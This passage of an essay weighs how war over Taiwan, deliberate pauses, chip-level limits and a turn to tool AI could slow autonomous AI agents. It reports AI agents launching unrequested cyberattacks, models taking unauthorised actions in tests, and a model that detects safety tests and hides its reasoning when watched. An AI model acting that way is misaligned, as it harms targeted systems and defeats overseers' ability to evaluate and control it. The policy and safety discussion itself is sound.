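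The derailment figures depend on when AGI is expected. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that if transformative AGI came by 2043, it would come in the last few years before then, so even a short interruption might push it past the deadline. They told readers who expect it within five or ten years to cut the derailment figures substantially. At the superforecasters' rate, the risk of a Taiwan conflict is 14% over five years, compared with 36% over fifteen. The 75% would fall too. A war in 2029 that postponed highly capable agents from 2031 to 2037 would not count as a derailment against a 2043 deadline.

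### Taiwan's share of the chips

A Chinese attack on Taiwan is probably the most likely way for war to derail AI. In 2019 the island made 92% of the world's most advanced chips, and Infobae's *Taiwán, NVIDIA y el futuro de la IA* (2026) still puts the share above 90%. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said early in 2026 that it was 97%, which World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk* calls a slight overstatement. According to Mint's *'No more wafers'*, Samsung and Intel are the only companies besides TSMC that can make leading-edge chips.

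Production in Arizona has begun to spread the risk. UDN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況*, a Taiwanese account of New York Times reporting from December 2026, gives estimates by the market researcher Handel Jones. TSMC's first Arizona plant processes about 30,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are printed on) a month using a 4-nanometre process, while the company processes 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month in Taiwan, some using processes two generations newer. Jones estimates that Arizona provides 10 to 12% of TSMC's supply.

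Chips made in Arizona will remain less advanced than those made in Taiwan. TSMC aims to start making 3-nanometre chips in its second Arizona plant by the third quarter of 2027, when it expects to be making 1.6-nanometre ones in Taiwan. Taiwanese rules require overseas plants to stay at least a generation behind, partly to give America and its allies a reason to defend the island.

Packaging is another weakness. An AI processor is a module of several pieces of silicon, including memory, that a factory must join precisely. TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so chips made in Arizona are flown to Taiwan for packaging before anyone can use them. In June 2026, CNA's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* reported a New York Times finding that advanced packaging had made the United States more dependent on Taiwan than before.

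Arizona may matter more for AI, though, than the 10 to 12% figure suggests. A wafer holds more than 60 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to UDN's *川普親赴台積電動土典禮！紐時揭為何美企仍難擺脫對台灣依賴*, and TSMC says the Arizona plant's yields match those in Taiwan. If AI developers outbid Apple and all other customers for the plant's entire output, it could make up to 1.8 million Blackwells a month, before defects. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that Nvidia used only about 20,000 wafers for its processors in 2022, and Arizona now produces eighteen times that many a year. Blackwell is older than Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. But if a company outside Taiwan could package the Arizona chips, losing the island would cause a severe shortage of AI chips rather than end the supply. Intel, TSMC's main rival in packaging, is the obvious candidate, and TSMC plans two packaging plants of its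 own in Arizona.

### What a blockade or invasion would do

A blockade would stop finished chips from leaving Taiwan and materials from arriving, but the plants would survive, so supply could recover once ships moved again. An invasion might wreck the plants, through fighting or through sabotage by Taiwanese staff, the Americans or the Chinese. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force", because the plants rely on constant contact with foreign suppliers of chemicals, parts and software. Even if China captured the plants intact and learned to run them, which would take years, it might keep the output for itself.

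A blockade or invasion would also do great economic damage. A report commissioned in 2022 by the American chip industry's trade association estimated that a blockade could cut economic output by 11% in America and 16% in China, according to the market-data site Finviz. Either event would bring a world depression, according to another article from the Council on Foreign Relations. Money for new chip plants would then be short when the world most needed them.

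Chips already running in data centres abroad would keep running. Developers would lose growth in compute, and the length of the delay would depend on how far better algorithms could make up for it.

TSMC's record in Arizona gives an idea of how long rebuilding would take. The company announced the project in 2020, broke ground in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024, after about three and a half years of building in peacetime with help from Taiwanese engineers. A plant whose shell is already standing takes less time to finish. Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* reports that TSMC was installing machinery in the second plant in October 2026, less than a year before it hopes to start production there. TSMC broke ground on a fifth plant on 4 December and intends to have ten.

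Replacing Taiwan's advanced output would take eight to ten plants the size of the first. The lithography machines might not be the main obstacle. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that each of ASML's most advanced machines can process about 60,000 wafers a year, so 50 to 60 would be enough, and ASML expected to ship 55 in 2022 alone. The true number is higher because newer chips need more passes through the machine. Skilled people and the many specialist suppliers now in Taiwan would be harder to replace. Five years seems a reasonable guess for a substantial recovery, and AI companies would get chips first because they can pay the most.

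### How likely a war over Taiwan is

The superforecasters' five-year window closed in July 2026 without the kind of conflict they had described. They had given it a 14% chance, or about 3% a year, so its absence is weak evidence that they were too pessimistic. In May 2023, Metaculus users were more pessimistic about the following years, giving a 29% chance of an invasion by 2030 and 40% by 2035.

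Observers in late 2026 disagree about how likely a war over Taiwan is. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, argues that many overstate the likelihood and that talk of an invasion in 2027 causes needless panic. The date comes from American reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, ordered his forces to be *able* to take the island by then, which is different from planning to do it. By contrast, Antena 3's *China a folosit inteligența artificială pentru a simula invadarea Taiwanului*, drawing on The Telegraph, describes China's largest naval deployment yet, with more than 100 ships near Taiwan in late October and early November. In November Xi said that unification must happen, though he spoke of seeking it peacefully.

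Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' claim that AI itself raises the risk has some support. World Journal's *美前議員示警：AI競賽恐促習近平奪台 拿台積電挾持全球* reported an October warning from Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman who now runs defence business at the software company Palantir, that if America is far ahead in AI, Xi may see this as his last chance to stop it. By contrast, the first Council on Foreign Relations article holds that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before large language models existed. It cites a Chinese proposal to stop domestic companies from using TSMC as a sign that Xi is not after the chip plants.

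These positions are compatible, because China might want to deny chips to America, as Gallagher worries, without wanting to own the plants. If China no longer relied on TSMC, it would have less to lose from the company's destruction. A risk of 3% a year still seems a sensible starting point, but it is likely to change with the state of the AI race.

### When war speeds technology up

Wars have also accelerated technology. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and American scientists exploded an atomic bomb in July 1945. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed some 130,000 people at its peak. Its managers feared a German bomb, so they built several kinds of plant for making bomb material without waiting to learn which worked best. A government would be unlikely to pay for that in peacetime.

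The Second World War advanced some early computing projects and set back others. British codebreakers had Colossus, an electronic machine for attacking German ciphers, working by early 1944, and the US Army paid for ENIAC, a general-purpose electronic computer, to calculate artillery tables. But in Iowa, John Atanasoff left an electronic calculator unfinished in 1942 to do research for the navy, and Allied bombs destroyed the Z3, a programmable computer that Konrad Zuse had built in Berlin.

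A critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that if rare events can knock AI off course, others might put it back on, such as an international race, an economic boom, or an expensive early AGI that solves the remaining problems. If each of these three has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 14%. Because the paper's technical figures leave AI off course in 99% of cases, nearly all of that 14% is added to the estimate for 2043, which rises from 0.4% to about 14%. With a 1% chance for each event, the estimate would be about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that it was reasonable to include such events.

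The 5% is as much a guess as the estimates it corrects, and the rescue matters only to people who think AI is off course. For people who expect highly capable agents within a few years, the events that could change that timing are mostly bad ones, such as war, pandemic or economic collapse.

A war over Taiwan would make AI more urgent for the US government but also create a shortage of chips. The government would have strong reasons to back AI as it once backed the atomic bomb, by paying for data centres, pooling the companies' researchers and overriding local objections. The US military has already used Palantir's AI targeting system in its operations against Iran. But most of the chip factories that AI depends on would be in the war zone, whereas the Manhattan Project's factories were at home, out of the enemy's reach. More money could not quickly replace the Taiwanese factories, so for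 at least the first few years the shortage would probably slow AI more than government support would speed it up.

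## The case that people can choose to slow or stop

A war over Taiwan would slow AI whether or not anyone wanted it to. Many people think governments and companies could also slow it deliberately, and already have most of the means to do so. Some want every country to halt work on more capable systems, while others, including the heads of the leading American companies, want only to pace that work.

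### Grace's answers to the reasons for not trying

As late as 2022, many people who feared that AI could kill everyone would hardly discuss slowing it down. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, spent months arguing with them and wrote up the result in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Their main objections were that restraint would hold back the United States and the more careful companies while reckless ones went ahead, and that nobody could coordinate the whole world. They also thought a campaign would alienate their friends in AI companies, convince too few people, and gain only a few years. Some thought it safer to move fast now and leave any slowdown until dangerous systems were close.

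Grace found it odd that the same people would happily spend decades trying to design a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything). She did not think that stopping others from building a dangerous one was obviously harder.

She thinks people commonly hold back from developing valuable technologies. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She infers that economic forces are weaker than people assume. However, neither case involved rivals spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop the technology first.

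She also rejected the idea that asking for caution betrays AI researchers. In surveys at the time, the median researcher gave AI a 5 to 10% chance of causing human extinction, which gave many researchers reason to want caution too.

Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, but admitted she had little evidence. Some evidence came in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. Within days, Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said that development needed to slow, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. The companies then slowed by only weeks. The leaders were easier to persuade than Grace's opponents expected, but the slowdown was much smaller than she had hoped.

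She thought even a delay of a year or two was worthwhile, because in the meantime safety research continues, relations between governments shift, and public opinion can turn quickly, as it did about Covid-19 in February 2020. She suspected that her opponents dismissed any delay that wasn't permanent.

### When racing pays

The objection about reckless rivals assumes that AI development is an arms race, so Grace modelled it as a game. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. Grace then added a chance, *p*, that any building at all destroys everything both players own. A player's expected payoffs are:

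| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| **Hold back** | −10 | 0 |

When *p* is zero, this is an ordinary arms race, and building is always the best move. In the case Grace worked through, where *p* is 50%, the best move is to copy the rival, because building alone loses one unit on average and holding back alone loses ten. Under the formulas, a player should always build when *p* is below 45%, never build when it is above 90%, and copy the rival in between.

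In these numbers, extinction is no worse than losing the race. If extinction is ten times worse, the 45% threshold falls to about 8%, so two players who think the danger is modest would both prefer that neither builds. But the 90% threshold stays the same, because a rival who is building has already created the danger. In this model, fear of extinction therefore gives players a strong reason to want an agreement but little reason to stop alone.

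A player who stops racing can also use the time to work on safety. In a fuller model, Grace let players divide their effort between capability and safety, with half of each player's safety work also protecting the other. Even with only a 7% chance of doom and a rival who ignores safety, the best choice was to put everything into safety and lose the race. That result depends on rivals using each other's safety work. Grace thought her models were probably not very good, and claimed only that the case for racing is far from obvious.

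The companies' own rules resemble the strategy of copying, because each company has reserved the right to loosen its commitments in response to competitors. Anthropic promised in 2023 to halt dangerous work, but in early 2026 it said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

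### Those who want a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If they are right, nobody in Grace's game has a reason to build, whatever rivals do.

Yudkowsky was earlier pessimistic about stopping. In a 2022 passage that Grace quotes, he wrote that restraint by the leading companies would only postpone disaster unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book, he and Soares explain how governments might stop this progress by acting on chips, training runs and algorithms in turn. They think states could find and monitor all the relevant facilities with little effect on consumer hardware,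 because training the strongest models takes so much computing power and electricity.

MIRI researchers drafted a treaty on these lines in 2025, for a coalition led by the United States and China. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime based on it:

- Governments prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute.
- Owners move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, where devices on the hardware check for prohibited training.
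- Inspectors track new chips from the factory, so that only monitored sites receive them.
- Governments restrict research that would make AI generally more capable or help people spread a training run across many places.

During a halt, people could keep using existing models, which are not catastrophically dangerous. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous one, inspectors would also have to monitor its use, even on small clusters, which might be prohibitively difficult. A halt is therefore practical only until someone trains such a model.

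Algorithmic research is the hardest part of AI development to police. Inspectors can review training on chips they monitor, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that this does not cover research in secret data centres. AI systems that can do research make policing harder still, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

A much larger group has endorsed a halt without choosing a mechanism. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed. Nobody can say when scientists would reach such a consensus.

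### Those who want pacing

The tech employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to use them yet. OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as quoted in CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

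By September Amodei thought that point had come. His first essay on pacing gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. He still thinks the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is the argument for slowing down late rather than early, which Grace had called plausible but left unsettled.

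Amodei proposes starting with outside evaluators who work inside each company and have much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree, with governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. In November he also outlined an American law that would require risk assessments, testing by agencies or licensed firms, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to develop its successor. Regulators could block training as well as release.

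On the same day, 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and Greg Brockman, its president. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and would raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

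Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* finds that the two plans differ mainly over who decides. Amodei wants legislation, while OpenAI relies on agreement among companies and does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, which come from its internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

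Neither essay proposes a stop, and Altman had also declined to call for one in September, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026).

Some proposals fall between the camps. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would start with a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those companies use only internally. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a simple way to enforce the pause is to make companies spend all their compute on inference (running finished models). Semafor reported that the group has also called for a temporary joint pause by the United States and China. "We're not exactly de-growthers," said Kokotajlo, who expects abundance once the risks are under control.

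### Infeasible, undesirable or both

Amodei rejects a full pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits would be great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer thought safe development was possible.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that the concern about authoritarian states only counts against a pause that China does not join. He also thinks America's lead is big enough to allow reasonable caution, though that depends on how China would respond. He wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part, which is a fair request. If Amodei would, he and the advocates of a halt agree about the goal and should work together on verification; otherwise, better verification will not change his mind.

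Even if everyone joined a pause, the benefits it delayed would be a reason against it. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. A long pause might lead to a great many avoidable deaths. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), Rodriguez answers that existing models could transform medicine and science, and that researchers have barely begun to use them. That makes a pause less harmful, but it would still delay some cures if stronger models would find them sooner.

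Amodei's belief in safe development is harder to assess, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei neither explains it nor says how he would find out that he was wrong. This matters because a company that promises to stop when it sees danger needs tests that can reveal it. With GPT-6 Astra, the two main methods, observing behavior in tests and reading the model's reasoning, had both become unreliable. Rodriguez reports that the model could tell it was being tested in about half of its safety tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone would read it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it.

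Anthropic wrote in June that developers can conceal training runs far more easily than armies can conceal missile silos. Many researchers are working on devices that would let a country prove what its chips are doing without revealing secrets, but these might take years to perfect. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that, in the meantime, American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading companies, with wide physical access and permission to read staff messages and work logs. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a precedent from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But inspectors with this much access to a rival's companies would also learn their trade secrets, so this plan needs more political will than one that relies on devices.

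### What companies have done

Anthropic paused some training in late summer 2026, after its models took unauthorised actions during tests. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set researchers who normally train models to work on safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that such measures were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

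The postponement Anthropic announced on 30 November was a precaution, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems, and had built restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

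Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had put off this stage of training for more than a month. *Same Song, New Ticker* takes that as evidence that the delay is real, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

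The same problem affects Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Work on safety, security and alignment (making a model's goals match its developers' intentions) is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. This could be a large loophole, since research on getting models to follow instructions better may also make them more useful.

Amodei intends the embedded evaluators to solve this. OpenAI agreed to admit them too, which gives some support to his theory that a leading company can get others to adopt better practices. But Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

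Anthropic kept to its product schedule, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and Claude Fable 5.2 ten days before it went public. It had made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June and, by Amodei's account, probably gave up much of a lead of several months.

OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". Its essay omits how long the pause lasted and how much compute it affected. *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (Los Angeles Times, 14 September 2026) reported that OpenAI had resumed training after a pause that followed its agents' attacks. OpenAI complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies apply similar standards, but outsiders don't know what standards OpenAI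 applies either.

Investors may have distinguished between a coordinated slowdown and a company's own delay. After the September calls for the whole industry to slow, Nvidia's shares fell 3% and Intel's 6%. Anthropic's rose about 7% on the morning of the November announcement, but the cause is uncertain because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Some analysts doubt the companies' motives. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI have grown large enough to encourage regulation and shape it to keep competitors out.

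The companies can end these slowdowns whenever they choose, and investors have committed money on the assumption that development will move fast. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years.

### A pause built into the chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired" pause of about ten years that would not depend on companies' promises. Chipmakers would stop producing processors that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, explained the proposal in an interview with Nautilus.

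Running a model, known as inference, means passing data through it while its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) stay fixed. Training also requires repeatedly calculating how each weight should change and updating them all, across a very large number of chips. Inference-only chips have a restricted ability to perform the operations that training needs, so even a huge number of them could not train a new frontier model efficiently. The restriction would apply equally to an AI system trying to train its successor. Designers could go further and make chips that run only approved models, or build a single model's weights into the silicon. Single-model chips already exist, but few people buy them because a better model soon comes along, a drawback that a pause would remove.

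The proposal also deals with a weakness in ordinary pauses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a scenario where America and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. If both keep adding chips during the pause, a side that cheats can reach the old frontier in less and less time, until the other side no longer has time to respond. Under the hardwired pause, the supply of training chips would stop growing and then shrink as owners replaced old processors with inference-only ones.

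The United States and China would both have to agree to a pause. Fithian and Holliday assume that each wants to pause if it can confirm that the other is doing so, but not that the two trust each other. Other countries matter because of their role in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands is home to ASML, and Germany to Zeiss, the only maker of the mirrors that ASML's best machines need. These governments could slow a superpower that refused to join, but Fithian thinks that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than reaching an agreement with it. Holliday suggests that the United States could pause alone for a while to interest China in a joint pause.

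Existing chips would be the immediate problem, because making enough replacements would take time. Inspectors would have to register nearly all the chips capable of training AI and verify that nobody was training on them. Fithian expects inspectors to find most of these chips, since they are expensive and businesses declare them for tax. Cheating would also require a very large number of chips. He estimates that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

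Better algorithms would weaken that protection. Astra took at least 400,000 chip-months on Fithian's figures, so someone with 1,000 hidden chips would need more than thirty years to repeat it. If the compute required halved every year, the same chips could do it in about a year after five years of pause, and in under two weeks after ten. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly than that if researchers could not run large experiments. Still, how long a pause could last depends heavily on this rate, as Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

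They say it could also fail if policymakers lack the patience to keep cooperating, if the census of existing chips is incomplete, or if the companies whose models won approval become privileged monopolists. They also suggest internationally governed sites where scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared research. These sites would need careful supervision so that nobody could use them to get round the rules.

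Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part. Neither government has agreed to slow AI by regulation, and President Trump dismissed the risks in September. Holliday expects that a cyberattack crippling important infrastructure could change what policymakers consider reasonable.

Even a successful hardwired pause would leave today's agents running, and probably make them cheaper. Companies could deploy many more of them and find better ways to organise the agents' work. Some agents could keep doing AI research, but nobody could test their ideas at full scale until the pause ended.

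## The case that AI can be steered away from autonomous agents

A pause, even one built into the chips, postpones the question of what developers should build afterwards. Some researchers instead want development to continue, but towards tools rather than agents. Their proposals vary in how much autonomy they would allow, and the best known has moved closer to agents since it first appeared.

### What each proposal would build

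Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, objected to imagining advanced AI as a single mind with goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) instead described comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that each do a particular kind of work, including developing new services. Together they could do what people expect of AGI, although no single system would need to plan across all of it. Customers could still order an agent for a job. In a talk at EA Global (2018), a conference on effective altruism, Drexler said that agents in this picture "are not central, they are products".

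Some of this came true. The agents that wrote Anthropic's prototype operating system divided up the work much as Drexler's services would. But each worker was itself an agent and the whole team pursued one assignment, so splitting work among many systems doesn't by itself keep people in charge.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, draws a clearer line. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; current version March 2025) opposes building AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. He worries least about systems with only one of these properties. His examples, in the chapter *Engineering the future*, are a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players (capable). He thinks systems with two of the properties need careful management. He calls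 any system without all three Tool AI, so the term covers some systems that act on their own.

Aguirre has two requirements for keeping such systems under control. People must make the important decisions, and any part that acts alone must come with a calculated probability of failure and a reason to believe the calculation, as engineers already provide in other safety-critical fields. For short programs, a mathematical proof can show, for instance, that a person can always shut the program down. He admits that doing this for large AI systems is very ambitious. He also concedes that cures for diseases would take longer and that AI would still displace a great deal of labour. He accepts these drawbacks because people can still build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, but may not get a second chance if they rush.

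Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose research helped found modern AI, proposes building AI without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning ways to act on the world, to be dangerous. The paper's proposed "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent but have no goals and very few affordances. Its world model would propose theories that explain the data and weigh them by how well they fit and how simple they are. Its inference machine would use the weighted theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The system's only action would be to report that probability.

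Scientist AI would also be trained differently. Today's language models first learn to imitate what people write, and then to give answers that people reward. Bengio thinks both stages can give a system goals that nobody chose, such as preserving itself. Scientist AI's training data would therefore label almost every sentence as a claim that somebody made. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the system would learn only that they wrote it, and would have to find the best explanation, which is probably that they are mistaken. A second label would mark proofs, measurements and hypotheses about the world. Users would put their questions in this second form to ask what is true rather than what a person would say. Training would never reward the system for the effects of its answers.

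*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) turns this reasoning into a theorem. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with a safety check, would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set threshold. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most *R* × *C*. Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among any group that fits the training target equally well, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could favour them. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect both to be small, because a great harm would take many coordinated wrong answers and nothing in training rewards that coordination. The theorem covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, not honest mistakes, misuse, or the safety of an agent built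 on top of it.

Bengio now wants to build that agent himself. His non-profit, LawZero, first plans to use the predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents. An agent would propose an action, the predictor would estimate the probability of harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. But in an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio acknowledged that agents are what "the world is demanding and building", and said that the next step was an agentic Scientist AI, although the project began as an alternative to agents. Software would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve the user's goal safely, and then choose among the actions. In an interview after Anthropic's flotation, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he still wanted companies to stop developing ever more capable systems.

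### How a temporary push could last

All these proposals are forms of differential technological development, Bostrom's term for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, which works on AI models loyal to individual users, defended the idea in *Technocalvinism*, a 2025 reply to Mechanize. He compares the Mechanize position to the doctrine that God settles who is damned before anyone is born, because both leave people blameless for what they do. He also points out that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts, so a society can understand a technology without putting it to its obvious use.

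His main example is solar power. Governments and investors supported it when it could not yet compete with coal. As production grew, it became cheap enough to sell without their support. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time total production has doubled, a pattern economists call a learning curve. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%.

Drago wants the same for "augmentative" AI, which helps a person do a task rather than replacing the person. He would support models that learn from one user's own knowledge and work only for that user, cheap models that small groups can run on their own hardware, and narrow systems like Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He expects tools to get feedback faster than agents because they will have more customers. He thinks the push has to come early because people who have lost their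 jobs to AI can't pay for tools that would have helped them keep those jobs. Like the founders of Mechanize, Drago has a company that would gain if readers agreed with him.

Drago doesn't work out when temporary support is enough, but economists have. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), by Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous, models an economy with a clean and a dirty product, in which researchers work on whichever promises more profit. A larger market and more past progress to build on make a product more attractive to researchers, but so does scarcity, which raises the price of the product that lags behind. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily buyers switch between the products when relative prices change. If ε is above 1, researchers move to whichever product is already ahead.

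Put tools in place of the clean product and agents in place of the dirty one. Leaving out a small term for the current year's progress, the profit from research on tools, relative to research on agents, is

(tool productivity ÷ agent productivity)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)),

where α is the share of production costs that goes to machines. Suppose α is one third and ε is 4, so that the exponent is 2, and suppose that agents have a productivity of 100 and tools 50. Research on tools then earns a quarter as much as research on agents, and nobody does it. A government could change that by making it pay four times as much. If researchers improve whichever product they work on by 10% a year, tools reach 73 after four years, when less than a twofold boost is enough, and 107 after eight. The government can then stop paying, because tools are ahead and researchers stay with them for the profit.

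Delay makes the shift to tools harder. If agents improve for another five years before the push starts, they reach 161. Research on tools would then have to pay more than ten times as much at first, and tools would need thirteen years to overtake agents.

With ε below 1, the push would fail because researchers would go back to the lagging product as soon as the money stopped. With ε between 1 and 1.5, using these numbers, researchers would keep working on tools, but people would still use more and more agents because a richer economy would buy more of both. A temporary push therefore works only if the two products are close substitutes. Solar and coal power nearly meet this condition, since a kilowatt-hour from either runs a fridge equally well, at least while the sun is out. The model also assumes that better solar panels do nothing for coal plants. For a temporary push to work with AI,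 tools and agents would have to be close substitutes, and better tools would have to do nothing for agents.

### Whether a tool can do an agent's job

Barnett and colleagues argue that tools are not close substitutes for autonomous agents, using housework as an example. A vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm can make a person faster, but the person still has to be in the room. If someone builds a robot that cleans a room on its own, a factory can make a thousand of them, which can clean a thousand rooms at once with no workers. Barnett and colleagues think the same applies to virtually every job.

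The comparison with solar power has a real difficulty, because a learning curve can reduce the price of an AI tool to almost nothing but can't reduce the wage of the person using it. Take a job that occupies an employee for ten hours at $50 an hour. A tool that cuts the time to two hours leaves a wage bill of $100 even if the tool is free. An agent that charges $20 and needs half an hour of checking costs $45. The agent's advantage shrinks or disappears when checking its work takes nearly as long as doing the job, or when a mistake would be very expensive, so tools should stay competitive longest in that kind of work.

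The fullest case against tool AI is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen. It responds to Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who had argued in the early 2010s that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. Karnofsky observed that a tool and an agent can share a first step, working out which action is best. The tool then displays that action, while the agent carries it out. He thought developers could simply stop after the first step.

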